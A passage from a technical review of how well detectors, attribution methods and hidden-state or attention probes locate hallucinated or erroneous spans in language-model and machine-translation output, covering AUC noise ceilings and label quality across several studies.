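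The study's main conclusion is that good detection doesn't imply good localization. A version of AdaTriple had the second-best average F1 of five systems for detecting false texts, at 0.609 against 0.611 for SelfCheckGPT. This shows that systems with similar detection scores can differ greatly in how well they locate errors. But AdaTriple isn't really an example of a strong detector that fails to locate errors, because neither score is high. If half the texts in a dataset are false, flagging every text gives an F1 of 0.667, which is what another of the five systems scored on three of the five datasets.

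The researchers also tested 40 "natural" hallucinated answers, taken unedited from an existing medical dataset. Three language models marked the errors and agreed well (an average span F1 of 0.87), but a human expert who checked 18 of the marks accepted one fully and another in part. Most of these answers reversed a study's whole conclusion, so it was unclear which words to mark. The lifts therefore apply to errors with a clear location, which may be a minority in this kind of text.

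These detectors use only the text, sometimes with evidence or other sampled answers, and not the hidden states of the model that wrote it. Chen and colleagues call their measure "localization faithfulness", but it measures only localization, not whether an explanation describes a model's computation. The same correction for chance would work for probes and attribution methods.

### How high can a score go when some labels are wrong?

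Even a perfect method will disagree with labels that contain mistakes. The noise ceiling is the best score it could get. For AUC we can calculate it if we know two numbers:

- a = the share of items labeled false that are actually correct
- b = the share of items labeled correct that are actually false

Pick one item labeled false and one labeled correct at random. Let A be the method's true AUC, the one it would have with perfect labels. There are four possibilities:

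| What the two items really are | Probability | Chance that the item labeled false scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels right | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| Both labels wrong | ab | 1 − A |
| Both items false | (1 − a)b | 1/2 |
| Both items correct | a(1 − b) | 1/2 |

Multiplying across each row and adding up gives

observed AUC = (1 − a − b) × A + (a + b)/2

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove the same formula in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. A perfect method has A = 1, so the ceiling is 1 − (a + b)/2.

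The last column of the table assumes that the labeling mistakes are independent of the scores, so a correct item with a wrong label must score no higher, on average, than any other correct item. If this holds and a + b is below 1, noisy labels move every method's AUC toward 0.5 but don't change the methods' order. With a + b = 0.35, for example, a true difference of 0.10 between two methods would appear as 0.065. Menon and colleagues present evidence that this simple relationship is essentially unique to AUC and to balanced error, the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates, so we can't use the formula to correct an F1 score.

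In the audit of LongFact++, Claude flagged 80.6% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. These are rates among truly false and truly correct items, so converting them into a and b requires knowing how common false items are. If half of all entities are false, a is 0.16, b is 0.19 and the ceiling is 0.82. Any other share gives about the same ceiling or a lower one. Obeso and colleagues report an AUC above this ceiling, 0.87, for a linear probe on long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, and the labels in this test came from the same Claude pipeline.

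A result above the ceiling should be impossible, but this first calculation treats every error that Claude missed as if Claude had labeled it correct. In fact, Claude missed those errors only because it never selected them for checking, and the test includes only selected spans. The misses are therefore absent from the test, and b is close to 0. The ceiling becomes 1 − a/2, which depends on what share of the selected spans are really false:

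| Share of selected spans that are really false | a | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| 40% | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.93 |

An AUC of 0.87 is possible, but if 30% of the selected spans were really false, only a perfect probe could reach it. The result of a smaller test is harder to explain. On 224 answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on the 70B model had an AUC of 0.933, which even a perfect probe could reach only if about half of the selected spans were really false.

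One explanation is that the real labels are better than the audit suggests. Obeso and colleagues say they didn't see the model introduce new mistakes when it rephrased the Wikipedia passages. But if it sometimes did, Claude would have been right to flag some of the "unchanged" entities. This effect would have to outweigh the fact that Wikipedia material is probably easier to verify.

The other explanation is that the probe partly predicts Claude's mistakes. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that AUC comes out too high when a method tends to give high scores to the same correct items that the labels wrongly call false. The paper studies whole answers to factual questions. Some automatic measures of correctness, such as word overlap with a reference answer, tend to mark long answers as wrong, and some measures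 of a model's uncertainty also rise with length. As a result, using an answer's length as its uncertainty score looked competitive under those labels. When a language model, which agreed better with human annotators, judged correctness instead, length came last.

The tower sentence shows the same effect on a small scale. If only "Gaudi" is wrong, two of the three marked words are mislabeled, so a = 2/3, b = 0 and the ceiling is 0.67. The AUC was higher, at 0.86, because the labeling mistakes are not independent of the scores. "Designed" and "by" score higher than most of the other correct words, perhaps because they are next to the error.

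Claude labeled LongFact++ under instructions to be skeptical of highly specific or obscure claims. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on labels from the same pipeline, so a probe could learn to give high scores to obscure details, including true ones. It would then get credit on the test set for repeating Claude's mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that the probe did not mostly learn quirks of the original annotator, Claude Sonnet 4. If it had, we would expect its AUC to drop when the more capable Claude Opus 4 relabeled the 224 answers. Instead, it rose slightly, from 0.933 to 0.941. But two Claude models could easily share a bias against obscure facts. A better test would be to have people check a few hundred of the test spans without seeing Claude's labels, then compute the probe's AUC against their verdicts. If it stayed around 0.87 or rose, the probe would be detecting false statements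 and not just predicting what Claude flags.

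## Do attribution methods point to the words people marked as wrong?

Attribution methods point to the words people marked as wrong more often than chance, but less reliably than models trained on error labels. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from machine translation, and most of it dates from 2021 to 2023. Translation researchers already had thousands of outputs with marked errors. They also had models that score finished translations. These models take the translation as input, so attribution methods can assign scores to the wrong words in it.

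In the standard setup, a scoring model reads a sentence and its translation and outputs one number for the translation's quality. Researchers train it only on ratings of whole sentences, without marks on individual words. They then use an attribution method to divide its score among the words, and check whether the words with the largest shares are the ones people marked as wrong. Fomicheva and colleagues, who proposed this as a benchmark in their study of rationale extraction, expected a match because errors guide people's ratings. A model that predicts those ratings well probably relies on the errors too.

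### How each method divides up the score

The scoring model in that study is a fine-tuned version of XLM-R, a language model pretrained on many languages. Unlike in the text generators described earlier, each token can attend to tokens on both sides of it. The model computes the quality score from the final hidden state of a special token that summarises the input.

Integrated gradients addresses the saturation problem of gradient times input. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the real one and averages the gradient along the way:

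contribution = (x − baseline) · (average gradient of f between the baseline and x)

For f = min(x, 1) at x = 2, gradient times input gave 0. Along the path from a baseline of 0 to x = 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in x gives a contribution of 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is how much f rises between 0 and 2. With many tokens, the contributions add up to the difference between the real score and the baseline score.

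The result depends on the baseline, though. People use a black image as the baseline for photographs, but text has no obvious equivalent. Fomicheva and colleagues used vectors of zeros for simplicity and expect a better baseline to improve the results.

The information bottleneck method adds noise to the hidden states at one layer:

noisy state = λ × (hidden state) + (1 − λ) × noise

Each position has its own λ between 0 and 1. An optimiser chooses these values to add as much noise as possible while harming the model's prediction as little as possible. In the translation "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal", "troops" gets a low attribution if the optimiser can add heavy noise to it with almost no harm to the prediction, and "withdrawal" gets a high one if it has to stay nearly intact.

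LIME works on the text itself. It removes random sets of words, records the model's score for each shortened version, and fits a simple formula to the results:

score ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here z is 1 if a word is still present and 0 if LIME removed it, and the weight w is the word's attribution. An error should have a negative weight, since its presence lowers the score, so researchers can flip the signs to rank errors first. But removing a wrong word doesn't correct a translation. Without "withdrawal", the Serbian sentence ends in "in" and no longer mentions the retreat, so its score could easily fall instead of rising. SHAP, a related method, averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words and has the same problem.

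Attention weights are cheaper because the model computes them anyway. Each layer has several attention heads. A head computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v for every token, and then mixes the value vectors:

weight of token j for token i = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

output for token i = sum over j of (weight of j × vⱼ)

Here d is the length of the key vectors, and softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. Fomicheva and colleagues averaged the weights over all heads and used the averages as attributions.

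A token with a high attention weight can still have little effect on the score, because its value vector may be tiny or the score may barely depend on that vector. Attention times gradient corrects for the second problem by multiplying each weight by the length of the score's gradient with respect to the value vector. For example, a token with a weight of 0.6 and a gradient of length 0.1 gets 0.06, while a token with a weight of 0.2 and a gradient of length 2 gets 0.4.

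### Results with labels from corrected translations

The table shows the AUC for three language pairs. Fomicheva and colleagues compared the attribution methods with random scores and two other benchmarks. One is the probability the translation system gave each word, which treats improbable words as likely errors. The other is a version of XLM-R trained on word labels.

| Method | Romanian–English | Estonian–English | Nepali–English |
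|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Attention weights | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Random scores | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Translation system's word probabilities | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Model trained on word labels | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Attention and integrated gradients clearly beat random scores, which suggests that the scoring model responds to errors. They work best for Romanian, where the model's scores also agree best with human ratings (a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for the other two language pairs). But the two methods are only about as good as the translation system's word probabilities, which do not explain a quality score.

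LIME did worst overall. On a larger set containing every sentence with at least one error, its AUC was between 0.51 and 0.55, compared with 0.50 for random scores.

The word with the most attention was an error in 52% of the Estonian sentences, compared with the study's reported 65% for a random word. The 65% looks wrong, because only 36% of the words in those sentences are errors, and a random word should be an error about that often. On the larger Estonian set, the figures are more plausible, at 45% for attention and 34% for random scores.

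The labels are also imperfect because they come from post-editing, the older method that flagged every word of the Serbian sentence. Training the scoring model to predict the amount of editing instead of quality ratings didn't consistently improve the match, even though the labels themselves come from editing. The AUC of integrated gradients rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for Estonian but fell from 0.73 to 0.69 for Romanian.

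Word rarity might explain part of the match between attributions and human error marks. Fomicheva and colleagues found that when the scoring model gave a translation a low score, the words with the highest attributions tended to be rare in the translation system's training data. When it gave a high score, they tended to be common. Translation systems probably get rare words wrong more often, so the attributions of a scoring model that only penalized rare words would still match some of the marks. The study has no baseline that ranks words by rarity, which would have shown how much of the match rarity explains.

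### Why the layer matters

These attributions are for hidden states inside the model, not for the input embeddings. A mistranslation is only wrong in relation to the source. In one Estonian example, the system translated the name "Pille" as "Pilate". The embedding of "Pilate" would be the same in a correct translation about Pontius Pilate, so it contains no sign of an error. The hidden state at "Pilate" can reflect the conflict with "Pille" only after some layers of attention.

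Integrated gradients matched the labels best at layers 9 to 11 for all three language pairs. Fomicheva and colleagues also trained a model on an easy task with planted errors, such as deleted or swapped words, and errors again had higher attributions in the later layers. The source words had very low attributions in this task, presumably because the errors were visible in the translation alone. With real translations, the source words mattered too. In the Estonian example, the source word "Pille" had a high attribution, as did "Pilate" in the translation.

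Attributions at later layers are harder to interpret, however. By layer 10, the hidden state at "Pilate" also contains information from other words, so a high attribution there doesn't necessarily mean that the word "Pilate" itself lowered the score.

The researchers also used a development set with word labels to pick the best layer, so the choice of explanation depended on word labels even though the scoring model needed none for training. This is much weaker supervision than training a probe, since it selects one of a dozen or so layers instead of fitting thousands of weights. Still, the results show how well attribution can match human marks when researchers choose the layer for that purpose.

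### A competition with purpose-made marks

The Eval4NLP shared task tested the same idea on words that annotators had highlighted to justify their own ratings. The organisers, Fomicheva and colleagues, used Romanian–English, Estonian–English, Russian–German and German–Chinese translations. The last two pairs had no training data, not even sentence ratings. Six teams took part, and they could train on word labels in the unconstrained track but not in the constrained one.

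| System | Romanian–English | Estonian–English | Russian–German | German–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICT-Kyoto: trained on artificial word labels | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| IST-Unbabel: trained on real word labels | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| IST-Unbabel: attention × length of value vector | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Gringham: similarity of word embeddings | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
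| HeyTUDa: combination of explanation methods | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| LIME baseline | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Random scores | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The numbers are AUCs for words in the translation. NICT-Kyoto, the overall winner, entered the constrained track, but its system did learn from word labels. The team made these automatically by comparing machine translations with human ones and treating the words that differed as errors. We can therefore learn little from its result about whether attribution finds errors without being trained to.

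IST-Unbabel's two entries, one trained on word labels and the other using an attribution method, make a more useful comparison. Training on labels raised AUC by 0.10 for Estonian and 0.06 for Romanian, but by only 0.03 for German–Chinese, where it gave lower average precision (0.47 against 0.50). The labels didn't cover German–Chinese, so they helped less there.

The choice of method can matter more than the quality of the scoring model. For Romanian, the LIME baseline and IST-Unbabel's attention entry both explained models whose scores had a correlation of 0.90 with human ratings, but the AUC was 0.63 for LIME and 0.88 for attention. If we had only the LIME result, we might conclude that a good scoring model doesn't rely on errors. We therefore can't infer much about a model from a poor match until we have tried several methods. The choice of method may also explain HeyTUDa's weak result,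 since the organisers note that the team computed gradients at the embedding layer.

Gringham's system did about as well as the attention entry on three of the four pairs. It compares the embeddings of the translated and source words and treats a word without a close counterpart as a likely error. It also computes its sentence score from these similarities, so it doesn't need a separate attribution method.

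We can't directly compare the AUC of 0.88 for Romanian with the 0.79 for plain attention in the earlier study. IST-Unbabel used different scoring models and scaled the attention weights, and the annotators marked fewer words. Each of these differences could have raised the AUC.

### Expert marks and planted errors

The scoring models discussed so far see only the source and the translation. In *The Inside Story*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) studied models that can also compare the translation with a human reference translation. COMET encodes each sentence separately and combines the results at the end, whereas UniTE encodes them together, so words in the translation can attend to words in the reference.

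Professional annotators marked the errors in English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English translations using the Multidimensional Quality Metrics scheme. The table gives the method with the highest average AUC for each model. Embedding similarity here means the similarity between a translated word and its closest match in the reference.

| Scoring model | Best method | AUC | Recall at K |
|---|---|---|---|
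| UniTE, source only | Attention × gradient | 0.660 | 0.294 |
| UniTE, reference only | Attention × gradient | 0.684 | 0.351 |
| UniTE, source and reference | Attention × gradient | 0.693 | 0.351 |
| COMET | Embedding similarity | 0.679 | 0.352 |

These numbers are modest, and a recall of about a third means the explanations missed most of the words that experts marked. Most of these translations are good and have only minor errors, so the marked words may have little effect on the model's output.

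The best method seems to depend on how the scoring model works. UniTE computes attention between the translation and the reference, but COMET does not. For COMET, embedding similarity and attention times gradient have nearly the same AUC (0.679 and 0.669), but embedding similarity has higher recall (0.352 versus 0.295).

One result in the appendix makes the COMET match less convincing as an explanation of the model's scores. Rei and colleagues computed the same embedding similarities with the original XLM-R, which had not been trained to score translations, and got an AUC of 0.664. Most of the match therefore existed before the model could produce a quality score, and that part can't explain why COMET gives a translation a low score. Training on ratings raised the AUC by 0.015, which is some evidence that COMET learned to represent errors a little more clearly.

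The researchers then planted about 2,600 serious errors in correct Chinese–English translations. For example, they replaced "Vietnam" with "Russia", and "greatly affect" with "greatly benefit". Some types of planted error were much easier to find with the explanations than the errors experts had marked, with recall up to almost 30% higher. Inserted text was the easiest to find. Some of these insertions are long and ungrammatical, and a longer error also has more words that an explanation could highlight, so I wouldn't expect the same recall on equally severe natural errors.

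COMET's explanations were worse than those of the UniTE models that use a reference at finding wrong names, wrong numbers and reversed meanings. Rei and colleagues take this as a sign that COMET itself is insensitive to such errors. It encodes sentences separately, so it might represent two different numbers similarly. The attribution method could also be at fault, since embedding similarity will miss an error if the wrong word and the correct one have similar embeddings. But earlier studies that did not use attribution found the same weakness in COMET, so Rei and colleagues are probably right. A simpler check would be to measure how far COMET's score drops when "Vietnam" is replaced with "Russia".

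In another example, COMET gave a German translation a low score, and the explanation highlighted mostly words that the expert considered correct. The researchers call the explanation faithful to the score despite this disagreement. They may be right, but we can't tell from a low score alone which words caused it.

### Explaining the system that wrote the translation

All these experiments explain a model that judges the text. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) instead examines NLLB-200, the system that produced the translations. Professional translators marked hallucinated and omitted words in 18 translation directions, with 144 to 197 sentence pairs in each. A word counts as hallucinated only if nothing in the source corresponds to it, so ordinary mistranslations don't count. For example, when the system translated "Bye," as "Hasta luego, amigo", the hallucination was "amigo".

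This definition suits a method called ALTI, which estimates how much each source word contributed to each translated word. ALTI splits each layer's output into the shares that come from different positions, then multiplies these shares through the layers. If 60% of a hidden state comes from one position, and half of that position's earlier state came from "Bye", then "Bye" contributes 30% through this route. A translated word is probably hallucinated if the source contributed little to it overall, and a source word was probably omitted if it contributed little to the translation.

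Dale and colleagues first tested whether such scores could detect bad sentences. Averaged over the 18 directions, ALTI had an AUC of 0.74 for hallucinations, compared with 0.79 for the probability the system gave its own output. For omissions, the contribution scores had the highest AUC of any method, 0.77. A detector based on unusual attention patterns scored only 0.53 for hallucinations, but 0.70 for omissions. In most heads, about 75% of the attention went to the end-of-sentence token, but leaving that token out barely helped. The poor hallucination result applies to one way of using attention to detect bad sentences, so it doesn't contradict the good results for using attention in the scoring models to locate errors.

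For individual words, Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2024), in *OTTAWA*, report these average AUCs on the same data:

| Method | Hallucinated words | Omitted words |
|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Word probability | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| OTTAWA, which aligns words by their embeddings | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dale and colleagues scored omitted words by probability by running the system backwards and measuring how probable each source word was given the translation. They describe ALTI as better than probability for both hallucinations and omissions, but the averages from Huang and colleagues show a tie for omissions. ALTI's lead on hallucinated words comes mainly from languages with plenty of training data, such as German and Spanish, where it scored 0.87 against 0.73. For languages with little data, such as Yoruba and Kashmiri, it scored 0.69 against 0.66.

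The two methods also make different mistakes. Word probabilities tend to flag the beginnings of words and sentences, where many continuations are possible. ALTI tends to flag the endings, because the system relies little on the source to finish a word it has started. Combining the methods improved the results, which suggests that each catches some errors the other misses.

Dale and colleagues also deliberately caused extra errors by scaling down the signal that carries source information into the translation. ALTI detected hallucinations better than the probability score on these translations (0.83 against 0.72), although it had done worse on natural ones. This isn't surprising, since ALTI measures the influence of the source, which the researchers had reduced. Results on induced errors may therefore not carry over to natural ones.

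### Few tests on large language models

Few researchers seem to have repeated this kind of test on large language models, perhaps partly because the practical need for it has shrunk. In *XCOMET*, Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) trained a single model both to score a translation and to label each token as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. Anyone who just wants to find translation errors can use such a model instead of using attribution to explain a sentence score.

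*Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent test. It compared human error marks with internal signals from Aya23-35B, a large language model from 2024, on translations in six directions. People had marked about 5% of the tokens, so random scores had an average precision of 0.05. A measure of how widely the model spreads its attention also scored 0.05. Uncertainty about the next token scored 0.10, and the better of two XCOMET models scored 0.16.

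None of these signals is an attribution in the usual sense. The attention measure shows whether the model's attention is concentrated on a few tokens, not how much any token contributed to a result. So the study is not evidence for or against integrated gradients or attention times gradient for large language models.

Sarti and colleagues also compared the methods with six professional editors who had corrected the same translations from a smaller translation system. One editor's changes predicted another's with an average precision of only 0.28. XCOMET reached 0.33, but average precision favours graded scores over an editor's yes-or-no marks. With the best threshold for each method, XCOMET's F1 was 0.37 and the editors' was 0.41.

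Other recent work uses attribution or similar signals but doesn't run the same test:

- *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) checks a new attribution method against the passage that contains the evidence for an answer. People agree on these passages very well (κ = 0.89), but the marks show where the right information is, not where an output is wrong.
- Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, judge attributions by how much they help a second model learn to translate. Attention helped more than integrated gradients.
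- *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) does predict hallucinated spans, but by training a classifier on attention statistics. Its success shows that attention contains useful information, as a probe's success would for hidden states.
- Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, compare a model's hidden states with and without the retrieved documents, on the theory that the documents should affect supported tokens more. They then smooth the scores because hallucination labels tend to cover several tokens in a row, so part of any match would come from imitating the shape of the labels.
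- *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) applies an attribution method to generated tokens and shows heat maps in which hallucinated tokens draw on nearby words, as filler words like "the" do. A few heat maps can suggest a pattern but not how often it holds.

Attribution is also harder to define for generated text. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers must choose whether to explain one token, a whole answer or its correctness, and whether to give credit to tokens, sentences or documents. Methods like integrated gradients need many passes through the model, which takes a great deal of compute for the largest models.

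*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns of a "self-attribution fallacy" when explaining a hallucinated word in a summary, a case very close to ours. The attribution covers only the choice of that word, given the source document and the summary so far. If most of the credit goes to earlier words of the summary, it would be wrong to conclude that the document had little influence, since the model also used the document to write those words.

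The setup used for translation would avoid this problem. Researchers could give a language model a source and a finished answer, ask whether the source supports the answer, and attribute the difference between the model's scores for "no" and "yes" to the words of the answer. Datasets such as RAGTruth already include human error labels to compare with these attributions.

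## Do hallucination probes fire at the passages people marked false?

A probe needs only hidden states and labels, so researchers can test one on any text with marked errors. Probes flag the passages people marked false more often than chance, and about as well as a trained annotator. But this evidence comes mainly from a 2023 study of hidden states, with about 2,100 test texts, and a 2025 study of attention patterns, with about 2,700. Later probe studies are larger, but their labels came from language models, so a high score shows only that the probe agrees with another model's fact-checking.

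### The first test on human marks

CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, summarize news articles, reply in chats using a given fact, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes. They sampled each token from the model's two most likely options so that the texts would include a fair number of mistakes. By majority vote, three annotators found a hallucination in 28% of the 4,684 summaries, 70% of the 924 replies and 54% of the 4,998 descriptions.

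The researchers then ran each text through the model again, recorded the hidden states, and trained two probes per layer, one after the attention step and one after the feed-forward step. Some probes were linear and saw one token's hidden state at a time. Others first took a weighted average over the response so far:

pooled state at token i = sum over j ≤ i of (weight of j × hⱼ)

weight of j = softmax over j of (q · hⱼ)

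Here q is a vector that the probe learns in training. Pooling lets the probe use earlier words, but it could also make an error harder to locate. If the probe gives a wrong word a large weight, that word's hidden state stays in the average for every later token.

The table shows the F1 with partial credit for overlaps. The last probe combines the predictions from all layers.

| Method | News summaries | Chat replies | Restaurant descriptions |
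|---|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Linear probe, best layer | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Pooling probe, all layers | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Separate expert | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

The pooling probe scored highest on chat replies, but there it covered only 24% of the distance between random flags and a perfect score, compared with 35% on summaries and 49% on restaurant descriptions. The linear probe was nearly as good on all three tasks, so most of the information the pooling probe uses is available in a single token's hidden state.

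This F1 mixes detection with localization. It counts flags in every text, including texts without errors, where any flag lowers precision. A method can therefore raise its score just by recognizing which summaries have no errors. The pooling probe was much better than the expert at picking out summaries that contained a hallucination, with an F1 of 0.75 against 0.55, so its higher score on spans may have little to do with locating errors more accurately. Scoring only the texts with errors would have separated the two abilities.

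The study also has no text-only baseline for spans. For whole summaries, the probe had an F1 of 0.75 and the best text-only checker had 0.68, but the researchers had only tuned that checker's threshold, not trained it on their annotators' marks. Some of the probe's lead could therefore come from its training labels rather than the hidden states.

### What it means to beat an expert

The researchers scored the expert against the majority vote of the three original annotators. If the expert marked an error that two of the three had missed, it counted as a false alarm. The expert also lost recall for not marking a correct phrase that two of the three had marked as an error.

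The probe had an advantage because the researchers had fitted its weights to thousands of the same votes. Suppose the annotators often overlooked wrong dates when the right date was deep in a long article. Training would then lower the probe's scores for such dates, which would raise its F1. So 0.55 against 0.40 means that the probe predicted the vote better than one expert did, but it may not be better at finding errors. The annotators also agreed least on news summaries, so the vote is probably least reliable on the task where the probe scored higher than the expert.

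New annotators could settle this by checking the passages where the probe and the expert disagreed, without knowing which of the two had flagged each passage.

### Planted errors and other tasks

A probe that responds to errors in general should also work on errors the model didn't make. CH-Wang and colleagues compared organic errors, which the model made itself, with synthetic ones, which they or others planted. The F1 scores below are for detecting whether a text contains any hallucination, so they can't show whether the probes still fire in the right place.

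| Trained on | Tested on | News summaries | Chat replies | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | Organic | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Synthetic | Organic | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Organic | Synthetic | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Random flags | Organic | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Testing on synthetic errors can overstate how well a probe trained on synthetic errors works. On restaurant descriptions, a probe trained on planted errors scored 0.99 on other planted errors but did no better than random flagging on the model's own errors.

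The most striking result is the drop to 0.17 on news summaries. Half of those summaries contained an error, so a score this low means the probe found only about one in ten errors. Having text written by people rather than Llama does not alone explain the drop, because people also wrote the synthetic chat replies and restaurant descriptions, where the probes scored 0.90 and 0.94. The errors were introduced differently, though. People edited the news summaries themselves, while for the other two tasks the researchers changed the source and left the response alone. This fits the researchers' suspicion that differences between the two news datasets explain some of the drop.

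Probes transferred unevenly between tasks. Those trained on chat replies or restaurant descriptions scored 0.67 and 0.65 on news summaries, close to the 0.70 of a probe trained on the same amount of news. Transfer to restaurant descriptions mostly failed. A probe trained on news scored 0.06 there, and one trained on chat replies scored 0.71, which is again the same as flagging at random. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that each probe may have learned quirks of its own dataset, and that there may also be no consistent hallucination signal to find.

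### Attention patterns on human marks

The second study with human marks uses attention weights instead of hidden states. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, the preprint of *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features*, worked with RAGTruth's human-marked texts, which six models had written. They fed each output and its source to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had written none of them, and recorded three numbers per token for each of its 1,024 attention heads:

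- how much attention the token gets, on average, from itself and the tokens after it
- how evenly this incoming attention is spread
- how evenly the token spreads its own attention over the text before it

Evenness is the entropy of the attention weights divided by its largest possible value:

evenness = −(a₁ log a₁ + … + aₙ log aₙ) / log n

It is 1 if all n weights are equal and close to 0 if nearly all the attention goes to one token. For example, it is 0.12 for four tokens with weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01.

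This gives 3,072 numbers per token. A small Transformer processes them for the whole output, and a final layer computes the most probable sequence of labels. Because that layer takes neighboring labels into account, the detector can learn that errors tend to come in unbroken runs. The detector is therefore much more powerful than a linear probe, and some of its accuracy may come from learning what annotators' spans usually look like.

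Ogasa and Arase also fine-tuned the same language models to read the text and predict which spans were wrong. This is close to the text-only baseline that the earlier study lacked. The table shows token-level F1. Its last row is calculated from the share of marked tokens in the test data.

| Method | Answers | Descriptions of data | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention features, Llama | 0.563 | 0.553 | 0.427 |
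| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.597 | 0.504 | 0.416 |
| Attention features, Qwen | 0.506 | 0.552 | 0.415 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | 0.586 | 0.549 | 0.404 |
| Flag every token | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Both approaches perform far above chance. The attention features clearly beat the fine-tuned models only on descriptions of data with Llama, and they do worse on answers with both models. The fine-tuned models also had the awkward task of writing out the character positions of each error, and a version that scored each token directly might have done better. On these human marks, there is little sign that attention patterns locate errors better than an ordinary model trained on the same labels.

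Results also varied a lot by type of error, which an average F1 doesn't show. In answers to questions, the Llama detector found 74% of the tokens in obvious unsupported additions, but only 4% of those in obvious contradictions of the source. In descriptions of data, it found 51% and 65% respectively. Contradictions make up 8% of the marked tokens in the answers but about half of those in the descriptions, so the detector may have had too few examples of contradictions in answers to learn from.

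In one example from Ogasa and Arase, a news article says 128 American parks will waive their fees for a single weekend. The summary says the parks will be free "on April 18-19 and 25-26". People marked that whole phrase. The attention detector flagged all of it except "on", and the fine-tuned model flagged nothing.

### Probes trained on a model's fact-checks

Obeso and colleagues trained probes on about 25,000 texts, far more than the studies above used. Claude 4 Sonnet with web search labeled the long answers in both the training and test data, so none of the following results measure agreement with human marks.

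During training, the researchers shift the loss from a penalty on every token to a penalty on the highest score in each span, so that the probe can give low scores to harmless words within a false span. Suppose that in the false span "born in 2002" the probe gives 0.1 to "born", 0.1 to "in" and 0.9 to the year (treating it as one token). The token penalties are about 2.3, 2.3 and 0.1, for a total of 4.7, most of which comes from the two harmless words. The penalty on the highest score is only 0.1. The researchers start with the penalty on every token because it makes early training more stable.

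The shift matters for localization because, by the end of training, only the penalty on the highest score is left, and it covers only tokens inside the spans that Claude picked out. Training then no longer penalizes high scores on other words. The main test also ignores those words, so a good result can't show that the probe gives them low scores.

The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Method | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
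|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's meaning varies when it answers repeatedly. For long answers, the researchers cut the text off just before a span and sampled ten continuations. GPT-4.1 then grouped the continuations that meant the same thing. If p is the share of continuations in a group,

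semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of p log p)

Ten continuations with the same meaning give 0, and two groups of five with different meanings give 0.69. This method uses no error labels, while the probe was trained on labels from the same pipeline that produced the test. The gap between 0.71 and 0.87 therefore can't be attributed to hidden states alone.

Another experiment suggests that access to labels isn't the whole explanation. Obeso and colleagues asked the models whether a sentence in their own long answers contained a hallucination, and got AUCs between 0.58 and 0.68. Fine-tuning the models on 10,000 examples labeled by Claude barely helped. The same kind of labels therefore helped a probe much more than a model that had to answer in words, although the researchers note that other prompts or training data might work better.

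Adapters are small sets of extra weights inside the language model that the researchers train together with the probe. They raise the AUC from 0.87 to 0.90, but they also change the hidden states that the probe reads, so 0.87 is the relevant figure for claims about what the unmodified Llama computes. Even with adapters, the probe caught only 72% of the false spans in long factual answers at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones.

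### Transfer to mathematics and other models

The probes' training data included no mathematics, and math solutions have no names or dates to check. Obeso and colleagues gave each solution the score of its highest-scoring token and tested whether wrong solutions scored higher than correct ones. The AUC of 0.86 suggests the probe responds to something broader than made-up names. It doesn't show whether the probe fires at the mistake, because the highest score could fall anywhere in the solution. Taking the highest score also favors long solutions, as it does long spans, and harder problems probably lead to both longer solutions and more mistakes. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe didn't beat semantic entropy (0.845 against 0.852).

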